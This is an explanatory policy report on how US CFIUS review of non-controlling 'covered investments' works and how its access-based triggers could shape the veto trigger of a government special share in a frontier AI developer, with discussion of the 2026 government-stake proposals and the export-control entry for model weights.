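# Access-based triggers for a government special share in a frontier AI developer: the model of US covered investments

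## What did the 2018 reform change, and what would a government special share do?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of US government departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. For most of its history, it could review only investments that might give a foreign investor control of the business. In 2018 Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which let the committee also review certain smaller, non-controlling investments that give the investor a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a role in important decisions.

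A government can also gain a say over a company through a special share, or golden share, which lets it veto named acts of the company however little the share is worth. No American frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, has reported issuing one. If one did, the drafter would have to decide which investments need the government's consent. The drafter could use the percentage an investor buys, or follow the 2018 US reform and use what the investor gets to see and influence.

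### CFIUS and the control test

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when Americans feared that newly rich oil-exporting countries would buy up key US assets. The committee could only watch and report. In 1988, after a wave of Japanese acquisitions, the Exon-Florio Amendment let the President block a foreign takeover, or order the buyer to sell, without first declaring a national emergency. In 2007, after a row over the sale of port operations to Dubai Ports World, Congress established the committee in statute. Heath Tarbert, then an Assistant Secretary of the Treasury, recounted this history to the Senate Banking Committee in January 2018 (*Testimony of the Honorable Heath P. Tarbert*).

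Before 2018 the parties to a deal chose whether to bring it to CFIUS, though the committee could also open a review on its own. The committee can clear a deal, clear it on conditions, or send it to the President, who can block it. The conditions, which practitioners call mitigation, can include governance measures, security requirements, monitoring, and the separation of a sensitive operation from the rest of the deal, according to *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), a study for the Defense Department. Since FIRRMA, the timetable has allowed 45 days for a review and 45 more for an investigation, with 15 extra in extraordinary circumstances, and then 15 days for the President (Congressional Research Service, *CFIUS Reform Under FIRRMA*, 2020). To block a deal, the President must have credible evidence that the foreign party might act to impair national security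 and must conclude that other US laws are inadequate to protect it. Courts cannot review the final decision.

Presidents used this power five times before FIRRMA, each time against an acquisition. The earliest was a Chinese state aerospace company's purchase of Mamco Manufacturing in 1990, and the latest was Broadcom's bid for the chip maker Qualcomm in 2018. According to Tarbert, CFIUS found that conditions or a prohibition were needed in fewer than 10% of the deals it reviewed from roughly 2008 to 2015, and in about 20% in 2017. Since so few deals reached a presidential order, most of these cases must have ended with conditions or with the parties abandoning the deal. CFIUS concerns can also lead a buyer to sell after a deal has closed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020) describes the case of Beijing Kunlun, a Chinese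 company that had invested in the dating app Grindr. In 2019 CFIUS raised concerns about foreign access to Americans' personal data, and Kunlun sold its stake.

The weakness of conditions is that somebody has to check compliance. Brown and Singh complained that officials wrote mitigation agreements under time pressure and that the government assigned no resources to monitoring them. They inferred that nobody enforced the agreements at all, which a shortage of staff can't prove, but their complaint about the shortage was fair.

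All of this depended on "control", which the CFIUS rules define as the power to determine important matters of a company, by any means and whatever the size of the stake. The committee therefore never worked from a fixed percentage. Brown and Singh counted this among its strengths, because CFIUS could look at more deals than it could have with a set figure such as 51%. The 2018 reform kept this test and added a second one with a lower bar.

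### Why Congress went further

Before 2018, CFIUS could not review a foreign investor's 5% stake in a start-up if the stake gave the investor no control, even if the investor talked to the start-up's engineers every month.

Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh did more than anyone to make this a political problem with their study for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a Pentagon office that looks to start-ups for solutions to military problems. They found that Chinese investors took part in 10–16% of all US venture deals from 2015 to 2017, up from an average of 6% from 2010 to 2015. The money was going into artificial intelligence, robotics, autonomous vehicles and similar fields, including some that the Defense Department hoped to draw on. An early investor in such a company learns the technology as it develops, at the same time as the Americans do. The government neither monitored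 nor restricted venture investing.

Besides minority stakes, Brown and Singh listed joint ventures, technology licences and assets bought out of bankruptcy as gaps. All three could move technology abroad without giving a foreigner control of an American company. Brown and Singh did not think export controls would fill these gaps. Export controls mostly cover specified products, and a young start-up may have no product yet or may not know that the rules apply to it.

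The venture figures count deals in which a Chinese investor took part, not how much technology left the country or whether it left through a board seat or a technical briefing. Brown and Singh conceded that they had too few examples to establish that China had a standard playbook for combining investment with other methods. One of their more concrete examples is Quixey, a Silicon Valley start-up that had the Chinese company Alibaba as both a large investor and a leading customer. By their account, Alibaba refused to pay for a custom contract, then used Quixey's shortage of cash to negotiate favourable financing terms. That pressure came through a commercial contract, which neither a shareholding nor a board seat measures.

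MacroPolo (2018) reported that the study circulated inside the government in early 2017 but was published only in March 2018, after Senator John Cornyn had cited it as an inspiration for his bill. Cornyn and Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced the bill, FIRRMA, in November 2017. At a January 2018 hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019), Cornyn told colleagues that China had exploited minority positions in early-stage companies to get intellectual property, trade secrets and key staff. He added that the Chinese had worked out which technologies were still too new to be subject to export controls.

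Tarbert, a Treasury official, raised a different worry, that some parties might be deliberately structuring their deals to fall just below the control threshold. He named no examples, so his testimony is better evidence of what officials suspected than of how often it happened. But the suspicion is reasonable, because any threshold for review gives parties a reason to stop just short of it, whether it is set at control or at 10%.

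According to Cornyn, opponents of the bill argued that it was regulatory overreach, that export controls could already address the problem, and that it would overload CFIUS with cases. The concern about caseload had some merit. Tarbert reported that cases had risen from fewer than 100 a year in 2009 and 2010 to nearly 240 in 2017, and that the share going to a full investigation had risen from about 4% in 2007 to about 70%. Cornyn replied that Congress should find the money CFIUS needed. Mike Crapo, who chaired the hearing, also wanted more protection, but he warned against discouraging a wide range of ordinary commerce that export controls had traditionally governed.

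### From the Act to the rules

President Trump signed FIRRMA on 13 August 2018. The Act kept CFIUS's power over deals that give a foreign investor control and added a category of non-controlling "other investments", which the regulations call covered investments. A covered investment must be in a "TID US business", meaning one that deals in critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It must also give the foreign investor at least one of certain kinds of access, rights or involvement, which Congressional Research Service analysts describe as extending review beyond controlling stakes. The Act also addressed Tarbert's worry by letting CFIUS review any arrangement that the parties designed to evade its review.

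Congress left much of the detail of the new power to regulation, and the Treasury introduced it in stages. It began with a pilot programme, in force from 10 November 2018, for foreign investments in businesses that make or develop critical technologies. Filing had previously been voluntary, but parties to deals covered by the pilot had to file a declaration. FIRRMA required the pilot to end by 5 March 2020. The full regulations, the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), replaced the pilot on 13 February 2020, extended the new review to all TID US businesses, and kept a filing duty for critical-technology deals.

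While the Treasury was drafting these rules, some commenters asked it to narrow the older control test too, because they thought its threshold was so low that it discouraged foreign investment. The Treasury refused, saying that Congress had not told it to narrow the definition and that changing a well-established standard would leave investors less certain. So an investor who escapes the access test may still fall under the control test, and CFIUS applies both without first asking what percentage the investor has bought.

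### Special shares and their triggers

CFIUS gets its power from a statute, whereas a special share works through the company's constitution. The constitution lists acts that the company cannot take without the government's consent, which might include selling the business, moving abroad, or admitting certain investors. The government may hold only a single share that pays no dividend and gives it no say on other matters, but that share lets it block any listed act even if every other shareholder is in favor.

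The veto trigger is the event that obliges the company to ask for the government's consent. If the government is concerned about who invests, the drafter has two main options for the trigger.

An equity threshold depends on the percentage of shares or votes an investor holds. For example:

> No investor may hold 10% or more of the votes without the special shareholder's consent.

An access-based trigger depends on what an investor may see, attend or influence. For example:

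> The company may not give an investor a board seat, an observer seat or access to unreleased model weights without the special shareholder's consent.

(Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds a usable copy can run the model.)

Suppose one fund buys shares with 12% of a developer's votes on the stock market and receives only the published accounts. Another buys 2% in a private round and negotiates an observer seat at board meetings. A clause triggered by the size of a shareholding would cover only the first fund, while a clause triggered by access would cover only the second. A charter could contain both clauses, and then both funds would have to wait for consent.

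### The 2026 proposals for government stakes

American politicians spent much of 2026 talking about public ownership of AI companies, so the design of a government special share now has practical relevance. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that the shares would go into a public fund, with voting rights, board representation and dividends for ordinary Americans. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, describes the bill as covering "systemically important" companies well beyond the developers, including semiconductor manufacturers.

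Three days after Sanders's announcement, President Trump told reporters that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said. That morning, his former AI adviser David Sacks had attacked the Sanders plan as nationalisation that would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still pursuing the idea later in June.

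OpenAI had already been moving in this direction. In April it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" (American Action Forum, *AI Brought to You by the Feds*), and on 2 July the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI with the public (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). The aim was for other AI companies to hand over similar stakes. Axios thought a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

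Anthropic appears not to have been in such talks at that point, but the evidence is thin. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) relays a Reuters report that relies on one unnamed source, and it includes no statement from the company. In November, Wu wrote that Washington had decided it wanted to own a piece of AI, but by early December 2026 no signed deal or enacted law had been reported.

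Nearly all of this talk concerns money, which is easily confused with control. An ordinary stake gives its holder a share of the company's value and, usually, votes in proportion, so a government with 5% of the votes can be outvoted on everything. A special share can let a government block a sale even if the share itself is worth nothing. The Trump administration has used both, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. It took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and earlier that year it announced a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the company. People often group the two together. The Cato Institute's estimate of roughly 20 federal holdings, which Lichtenberg cites, includes equity, warrants and golden shares, so it does not show how many of those holdings carry a veto. The R Street Institute's *The Siren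 Song of the Golden Share* (2026) is also named after the golden share, although the OpenAI and Sanders proposals that prompted it are both plans for equity.

There is a good argument for keeping a special share separate from an equity stake. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that owning shares is a poor way to steer companies and may give the companies more influence over the government. Its main example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but has not turned them green, while the state's dependence on those companies has held back its own climate policy. One country's experience with oil proves little about AI, but the mechanism is plausible, and Axios noted a version of it in the OpenAI offer. In July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.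 Owning 5% of the company would give the government a financial reason to approve the release, while a special share with no dividend or resale value would not.

How much a veto trigger matters also depends on the size of the government's stake. Under the Sanders bill, the government's fund would hold half the stock, with votes and board seats, and could block most things by voting against them. With OpenAI's 5%, it could block almost nothing. A trigger matters most when a government holds few shares or none and the veto is its only power over who else may invest.

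## When does a minority investment count as a covered investment?

The definition of a covered investment is short, but most of the terms in it have long definitions of their own. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment* section and the definitions around it come down to five questions:

1. Is the investor foreign, and outside the small group of exempt ("excepted") investors?
2. Is the investor acquiring equity, or something that can turn into equity?
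3. Is the target a TID US business in which the investor does not already hold a majority?
4. Would the investor control the business? If so, the deal is not a covered investment, but CFIUS can review it under the older control test.
5. If not, does the investor get technical information, a board or observer seat, or a part in certain decisions?

Any one item from question 5 is enough, and none of the questions sets a minimum stake.

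The regulations contain dozens of short examples about hypothetical firms. The Treasury Department included them for information only, and they do not change the meaning of the rules. Many are also written as if there were no other relevant facts, but a real deal always has some.

### Foreign investors and the exempt few

A "foreign person" is a foreign national, government or company, or any entity that one of these controls. A Delaware company is therefore foreign if a foreign parent controls it. A company incorporated abroad is not foreign if Americans ultimately own most of its equity and no foreign shareholder controls it. An investment fund's status depends partly on where its general partner (the firm that runs the fund) directs the fund's activities. A fund registered in the Cayman Islands and run by Americans from California would normally count as American.

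Congress told the Treasury to limit the new power to certain categories of foreign investor. The Treasury did this by exempting investors with close ties to a few allies, which it chose for their intelligence sharing and defence ties with the United States. The Treasury Department's *CFIUS Excepted Foreign States* page lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Investors from all other countries, including France and China, face the same legal test. CFIUS points out that FIRRMA does not single out any country.

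A British company is not exempt just because it is British. It and each of its parents must meet all of these conditions:

- Its place of incorporation and its main place of business are in an excepted state or the United States.
- At least 75% of its directors, and 75% of its board observers, are Americans or nationals of excepted states.
- Any foreign investor with 10% or more of it comes from an excepted state.
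- Americans and investors from excepted states together hold a majority of it if its shares trade mainly on an exchange in one of those countries, or 80% if they do not.

So a London fund in which a German insurer holds 12% of the votes is not exempt. A company is also not exempt if, in the past five years, it has been convicted of a US felony or CFIUS has notified it of a material breach of a mitigation agreement. A company can also lose the exemption after the deal. If it moves its main office to Singapore within three years, for example, it loses the exemption for that deal from the completion date.

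These percentages concern who is behind the investor, not how much of the American company it buys. The Treasury relaxed some of them after comments on its draft, for instance by lowering one from 90% to 80%. It refused to treat listed and unlisted companies alike because one share typically carries one vote in a listed company, while minority shareholders in a private company may have rights far out of proportion to their stakes. This reason is also relevant to special shares.

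The exemption applies only to covered investments, so CFIUS can still review a deal that gives a British investor control of an American business. Investors have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, because CFIUS issues no certificate.

Some commenters wanted a further exemption for "trusted investors" with a good record at CFIUS, wherever they came from, but the Treasury declined. Since May 2025 it has been piloting a milder measure, the Known Investor Program, in which frequent investors answer detailed questions before they file. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the fast track should start in 2027. According to CFIUS, the programme will not change which deals the committee can review, so known investors will still need an answer from the committee, though they may get it sooner.

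### Equity in a sensitive business

The CFIUS rules define an "investment" as the acquisition of an equity interest, so a pure contract does not count. In one of the Treasury Department's examples, a foreign company that takes a licence to manufacture with the technology of an American maker of armoured personnel carriers, or that orders the maker's whole annual output, has not made an acquisition that CFIUS can review. When commenters asked how the new rules would treat technology transfers, the Treasury referred them to the export control regulations.

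The covered investment rule leaves open the gap for technology licences that Brown and Singh described in their Pentagon study. If two foreign companies receive the same source code from an American firm, one as a 1% shareholder and the other as a paying customer, CFIUS can review only the shareholder's investment. That is reasonable for a committee that exists to review investment, but the source code is equally exposed in both cases.

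Calling a deal a contract or a loan does not always exempt it from review, though. FIRRMA's rule against evasion still applies, for instance when a foreign company sends money to an American who buys the shares on its behalf. An ordinary loan is not reviewable by itself, even if it is secured by the borrower's assets. But if a foreign bank lends to a TID US business and receives dividends and one of fifteen board seats in return, the loan is a covered investment, because those are rights that normally belong to shareholders rather than lenders.

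The target must be a TID US business, and a business can qualify quite easily. The critical technologies the term covers are mostly items under export controls. If a wholly owned subsidiary designs the critical technology, an investor who gets a board seat at the parent has made a covered investment. A firm that stopped making a critical technology six months ago still qualifies if it has kept the equipment, intellectual property and know-how. The business must also be "unaffiliated", meaning the investor doesn't already directly hold more than half of its votes or have the right to appoint more than half of its board.

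### Control comes before access

A deal that gives the investor control can't be a covered investment, so the parties first have to determine whether the investor would have control. Control is the power to decide important matters for the company, and the *Control* section of the Code of Federal Regulations lists ten kinds. They include merging, selling the main assets, moving or closing research facilities, setting the budget, making or ending major contracts, and hiring or dismissing senior managers. The power to decide them can come from votes, board seats, a contract or an informal understanding.

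Four of the official examples show how little the percentage settles:

| Foreign investor's stake | What comes with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Power to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | An irrevocable agreement to stay passive, with two minority protections | No |

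A 10% equity threshold would misclassify all four stakes, because only the two smaller ones give control.

"Minority protections" are powers that small shareholders commonly negotiate to stop the majority from cheating them. The rules list six that do not amount to control by themselves. They include the powers to block the sale of substantially all the company's assets, to block contracts between the company and its majority investors, and to buy extra shares to avoid dilution. CFIUS decides case by case whether other protections amount to control.

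Before FIRRMA was enacted in 2018, CFIUS could not have reviewed the 13% investor's deal, which came with one board seat out of seven and some standard minority protections. Now the board seat makes the deal a covered investment if the company is a TID US business and the investor is not exempt. The 20% investor's position is less clear because the access test does not repeat the exemption for minority protections. If that investor can block a contract that would license a critical technology to the majority shareholder, the veto might well count as involvement in decisions about the technology.

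The definition of control names a "special share" as one means of obtaining it. CFIUS could therefore find that a foreign government with a golden share controls an American company, even if the government owns almost none of it. That would depend on which vetoes the share carries. A veto over the sale of all the company's assets would not be enough on its own, because it is on the list of minority protections. A veto over moving the research laboratories probably would be enough, because the location of research facilities is one of the ten important matters. The US government isn't a foreign person, so its own special share would not need CFIUS review, but many golden shares give their holders control by the committee's standard.

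Under the control rules, a foreigner may buy 10% or less of the votes in a US business without triggering the control test, if the purchase is solely for passive investment. The definition of passive excludes any investor who gets one or more of the three things in question 5, so a 3% investor with a board seat can't rely on this rule.

### Technical information

The Code of Federal Regulations defines "material nonpublic technical information" in two ways. For critical infrastructure, it is any knowledge outside the public domain of the infrastructure's design, location or operation, including its security weaknesses. The standard is narrower for critical technologies, because the information must also be *necessary* to design, develop, test or make the technology. An unpublished list of failed approaches, for example, would save a competitor a lot of time, but it isn't obviously necessary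 to build anything.

The rules give one example that counts as access to technical information and one that does not. In the first, a foreign company buys 4% of a business that services the control system of a large oil pipeline, and the terms give the investor the system's source code. In the second, a foreign fund buys 5% of a company that is developing a critical technology, and the company will tell the fund when it has finished a demonstration prototype. This does not count because the message will leave out any technical detail.

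The Treasury added the milestone example because commenters had asked about the updates that minority investors typically receive. Commenters also asked whether the definition covered only information for reverse engineering a product. The Treasury replied that such information may count but is not the limit, and that each case depends on its facts. Financial information about a company's performance never counts. The examples don't settle how to treat the many ordinary investor communications that fall between a one-line milestone and a full set of design files, such as a slide on test results or a call with the chief engineer.

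The definition of "technical information" also seems to have a gap, because it covers infrastructure and critical technologies but not personal data. A company that is a TID US business only because it holds millions of people's health records has no technical information in this sense. An investor who obtained a copy of those records, but had no board seat and no say in how the company handles them, would not clearly meet the test as written.

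### Board seats and observers

The board rule is the simplest of the three. It covers a seat on the board or an equivalent governing body, a right to observe its meetings, or a right to nominate someone to it. In the Treasury's example, a deal is a covered investment when a foreign company buys 4% of a manufacturer of a critical technology and its representative may observe board meetings without voting.

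CFIUS does not have to show that the board discusses anything sensitive. An investment that comes with an observer seat counts even if the board discusses only office leases and pensions. The rule covers some harmless deals, but anyone can apply it by reading the shareholders' agreement. Access to technical information is closer to what the government is worried about, but much harder to define. The cruder rule would suit a special share well, because the company must know in advance whether it needs consent.

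### A part in decisions

For an investor's part in decisions to count, it must be "involvement" in "substantive decisionmaking" about a sensitive subject.

The threshold for involvement is low. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Involvement* section lists five forms:

- giving input into a final decision
- consulting with or advising the person who decides
- using a special approval or veto right
- sitting on a committee that can make decisions
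- advising on the appointment of officers, or selecting employees, who take part in such decisions

An investor with a right to be heard is involved even if the company ignores everything it says.

Substantive decisionmaking is the process by which a company decides significant matters. The Code of Federal Regulations gives nine kinds:

- prices, sales and particular contracts
- supply arrangements
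- strategy and the development of the business
- research and development, including its budget and where it happens
- where to manufacture
- who may have access to critical technologies, critical infrastructure, technical information or personal data
- physical security and cybersecurity
- how the company collects, uses and stores personal data
- strategic partnerships

Strictly administrative decisions do not count.

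That list covers most of what a company's management does, but a decision counts only if it concerns the use, development, acquisition or release of critical technologies, the running or supply of critical infrastructure, or the handling of Americans' sensitive personal data. An investor in a company that makes both a radar component and garden furniture can help set the price of the furniture without meeting the test.

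In the main official example, a foreign company buys 4% of a business that runs a container terminal at a strategic seaport and gets the right to approve which customers may use the terminal. That right counts as involvement in running critical infrastructure, while a right to decide whether to claim certain tax credits connected with the terminal would not. In another example from the Treasury Department's rule, a foreign company buys 4% of a manufacturer and gets the right to be consulted when the manufacturer licenses a critical technology to others. The consultation right is enough to make this a covered investment, even though the foreign company has no veto.

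### Unused rights, small stakes and ordinary votes

An investment can be covered even if the investor never uses its rights. When commenters asked whether theoretical or potential access to technical information would count, the Treasury Department replied that its power begins once the investor has been given access, regardless of whether or when the investor uses it. Involvement likewise means a right or ability to take part, "whether or not exercised". This makes the test much easier to apply, since the parties can usually work from the deal documents before anybody has attended a meeting or opened a file.

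Promising not to use the rights may not help either. In one control example, a foreign company buys half the votes in an American business and agrees not to use them for ten years. CFIUS can still review the deal as one that could give control. The 20% investor in the table above avoided this because its agreement was irrevocable and completely ruled out control. An investor who wants to avoid the access test should probably give up the right permanently too.

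Informal access is harder to detect because it doesn't appear in the deal documents. For example, a founder might brief a friendly shareholder every month with nothing in writing. An informal arrangement could still qualify, because the definition of involvement includes an "ability" to participate as well as a right.

An investment that meets the test is covered whatever percentage of the votes the investor acquires. Commenters asked for an exemption for small investments, or for investments in companies with little revenue. The Treasury refused, saying that it judges each deal on its facts and that size is only one of them. Either exemption would have been hard to justify, because a 1% shareholder with the source code knows as much as a 30% shareholder who has it, and a start-up with no revenue may own the most important technology.

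The Treasury could not measure the cost of this refusal well. To estimate how many small businesses the rules might affect, it used a government survey of deals in which foreigners bought at least 10% of the votes in a US business. The survey recorded 832 such businesses in 2018, and 576 of the deals were worth less than $50 million. The Treasury acknowledged that the survey left out stakes below 10%, which the new test was largely written to cover.

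Ordinary voting rights do not on their own make a minority investment a covered investment, because the rule on involvement in decisions excludes involvement through the voting of shares. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations' section *Transactions that are not covered investments*, a foreign company buys 7% of the voting shares of a TID US business on the open market as a passive investment. The purchase is not a covered investment, even though the company may vote on everything other shareholders vote on.

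Without this exclusion, nearly every foreign purchase of voting shares in a sensitive company might need checking. But the exclusion leaves a gap for large shareholders. A foreign investor with 15% of the votes, but no board seat or special rights, can probably still get managers' attention and may swing a close vote on a merger. Unless its votes amount to control, CFIUS can't review the purchase. An equity threshold of 10% would cover that investor.

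### When the terms change later

An investor could buy shares with no rights attached and ask for a board seat a year later. The rules address this by treating a change in an existing investor's rights as a separate transaction if it could result in control or a covered investment. In one of the Treasury Department's examples, a foreign company holds 10% of a TID US business with no special access. The business later enlarges its board and lets the investor appoint a director. CFIUS can review that change even though no shares were transferred.

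Suppose CFIUS has cleared a 4% stake with an observer seat, and the investor buys another 5% a year later. The second purchase is a covered investment if the new shares come with the right to appoint a director. If they come with no new rights, it isn't, and the investor can more than double its stake without a new review.

Once CFIUS has cleared a foreign company's direct acquisition of control, the same company can generally buy the rest of the business without another review. In the Treasury's example, the company raises its stake from 40% to 100%. This exemption does not cover an investor that CFIUS has cleared only for an observer seat.

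It is harder to tell when a contingent interest counts. Contingent interests, such as convertible notes and warrants, are not yet shares but can become shares. If the holder gets a board seat or technical information immediately, that counts from the start. If the rights arrive only on conversion, CFIUS considers how close conversion is, whether the holder can bring it about, and whether what the holder will receive can already be determined. If a note converts into an unknown number of shares, and only after an event outside the holder's control, CFIUS would disregard it until conversion became imminent. If the holder can choose to convert into half the company after six months, CFIUS may count the future rights from the start.

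Where filing was mandatory, some parties arranged for the investor to take its shares first and for its rights to "spring" into being after CFIUS had finished. Treasury guidance published in May 2023 closed off this approach. If an investor acquires 25% of a company on 1 July and its right to control the company is deferred until CFIUS finishes, the deal still counts as completed on 1 July. Any mandatory filing is therefore due by 1 June, as White & Case's *New CFIUS Guidance Negates Use of “Springing Rights” for Mandatory Filings* explains. Covington's *CFIUS Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Information About Limited Partner Investors* (2023) warned that the guidance made the timing of filings in multi-stage deals uncertain.

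### Investors behind a fund

Much of the money in private companies comes through funds. The general partner chooses and manages the investments, while limited partners supply most of the money and usually stay in the background. A foreign limited partner may have a place on the fund's advisory board, which looks a bit like a board seat. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds* section keeps this from turning the limited partner's indirect stake into a covered investment, on six conditions:

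- A general partner or its equivalent has exclusive management of the fund.
- That general partner is not foreign.
- The advisory board cannot control the fund's investment decisions, or the general partner's decisions about companies in the portfolio.
- The limited partner has no other way to control the fund, such as a power to dismiss the general partner on its own.
- The limited partner gets no technical information through the advisory board.
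- The investment gives it none of the three kinds of access, rights or involvement in the ordinary test.

The Treasury said that a limited partner who fails one of these conditions is not presumed to have made a covered investment, and that whether the investment is covered would depend on the facts. The conditions don't limit the size of the partner's contribution, so a foreign investor could supply most of a fund's money and still meet them.

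CFIUS can also review an exempt investor's deal because of who owns the investor. In one of the Treasury Department's examples, an exempt company buys 4% of a TID US business. A foreign company that is not exempt owns 3% of the buyer, and the deal documents give the foreign company access to the target's technical information. The deal is a covered investment because of that 3% owner, whose indirect share of the target is about 0.12%.

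### One 4% deal, term by term

In a hypothetical example, Aldersund Capital, a Danish fund, buys 4% of Larkfield Sensors, an American company that designs a radar component on the list of critical technologies. Aldersund gets ordinary voting shares and the annual accounts. Aldersund is foreign and not exempt, it is buying equity, and Larkfield is a TID US business. But this is not a covered investment, because Aldersund gets neither control nor any of the three things in question 5.

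Each row below makes one change to that deal.

| Change to the deal | Covered investment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aldersund may send an observer to board meetings | Yes | Observers count, even without a vote |
| Aldersund may nominate a director and never does | Yes | An unused right still counts |
| Larkfield sends monthly revenue figures | No | Financial performance is not technical information |
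| Larkfield announces when its prototype works | No | A bare milestone has no technical detail |
| Larkfield sends the unpublished design files needed to build the component | Yes | The files are technical information |
| Larkfield must consult Aldersund before licensing the component | Yes | Consultation is involvement |
| Larkfield must consult Aldersund on its payroll provider | No | The decision is administrative |
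| Aldersund can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | No | This is control, which CFIUS reviews separately |
| Aldersund buys 9% instead of 4% | No | More votes alone do not meet the test |

Even with the observer seat, the deal would not be a covered investment if Aldersund were a British fund that met all the conditions for exemption. A purchase of 0.5% instead of 4% would still be covered. If Aldersund bought the shares this year and got the seat next year, the deal would become reviewable when it got the seat. If Aldersund instead invested in an American-run fund that bought the shares and took the seat itself, Aldersund could sit on that fund's advisory board without making a covered investment, as long as it met the six conditions.

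In the hardest version, Aldersund buys its 4% with no special rights and, in the same week, signs a separate engineering contract under which Larkfield sends it the design files. The share purchase alone gives no access, and the contract alone is not an investment. But Aldersund is now a shareholder, so CFIUS could treat the contract as a change in its rights, or treat the whole arrangement as an attempt at evasion. None of the official examples covers exactly this case. If Aldersund had signed the same contract without buying shares or planning to evade review, only export controls would have applied.

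## Does the US test reach a frontier AI developer?

The test probably reaches any frontier developer with a popular chatbot, because of what users type into the chatbot rather than because of the model. A covered investment can arise only in a TID US business, and a developer could become one through critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The weights of the largest closed models were on a list used to define "critical technologies" from January 2025 until the Commerce Department removed them on 19 November 2026.

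This matters only for investors who don't get control, since the older control test applies to any American business.

### A list borrowed from export control

The definition in eCFR's *Critical technologies* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations) does not mention AI. It refers to lists and controls that exist for other purposes:

- weapons and defence services on the US Munitions List
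- some of the items on the Commerce Control List
- nuclear equipment, materials, software and technology
- nuclear facilities
- dangerous pathogens and toxins
- technologies that the government controls as "emerging" or "foundational" under section 1758 of a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act

The important list for AI is the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to decide which exports need a licence. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control. An item on the list is a critical technology only if BIS controls it under a multilateral regime, or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening.

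CFIUS relies on BIS's export control list, so it doesn't have to keep its own technical list, and exporters already have to know what the BIS list contains. But whenever BIS adds or removes an entry for export reasons, it also changes the reach of investment review.

### Entry 4E091

BIS made such a change in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule mostly covered advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for model weights. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the entry excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

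The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world. BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners. The threshold could also rise, because the entry exempted any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model. If matching it took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer need a licence.

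BIS put the licence requirement under regional stability, one of the reasons for control that make a listed item a critical technology. So, without any change to the Treasury's rules, an American company that developed such a model became a TID US business, and an investor could no longer see its weights without risking a CFIUS review.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule behind this arrangement and had told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. BIS sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

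Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, about the press release. In a decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that a blanket refusal to enforce a regulation was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. It also found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force until Commerce finished rescinding it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring an export control case.

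The GAO was deciding a question about congressional oversight, not whether weights were still a critical technology for CFIUS while nobody enforced the control. The CFIUS definition depends on the list and the reason for control, and both were still in the regulations, so a careful investor would have assumed that 4E091 counted. One could argue that it didn't, because an item that everyone may export without consequences is hardly "controlled".

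That question now applies only to past deals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this also removed the entry for model weights. The new rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule, but for now no entry on the Commerce Control List is written for model weights.

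A developer may still deal in critical technologies if it designs its own chips. BIS controls the most advanced AI chips, and the technology for making them, for reasons of regional stability, so such a developer could be a TID US business. The technical information that counts would then be about the chip, so an investor would meet the test by seeing the chip design but not by seeing only the weights.

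### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

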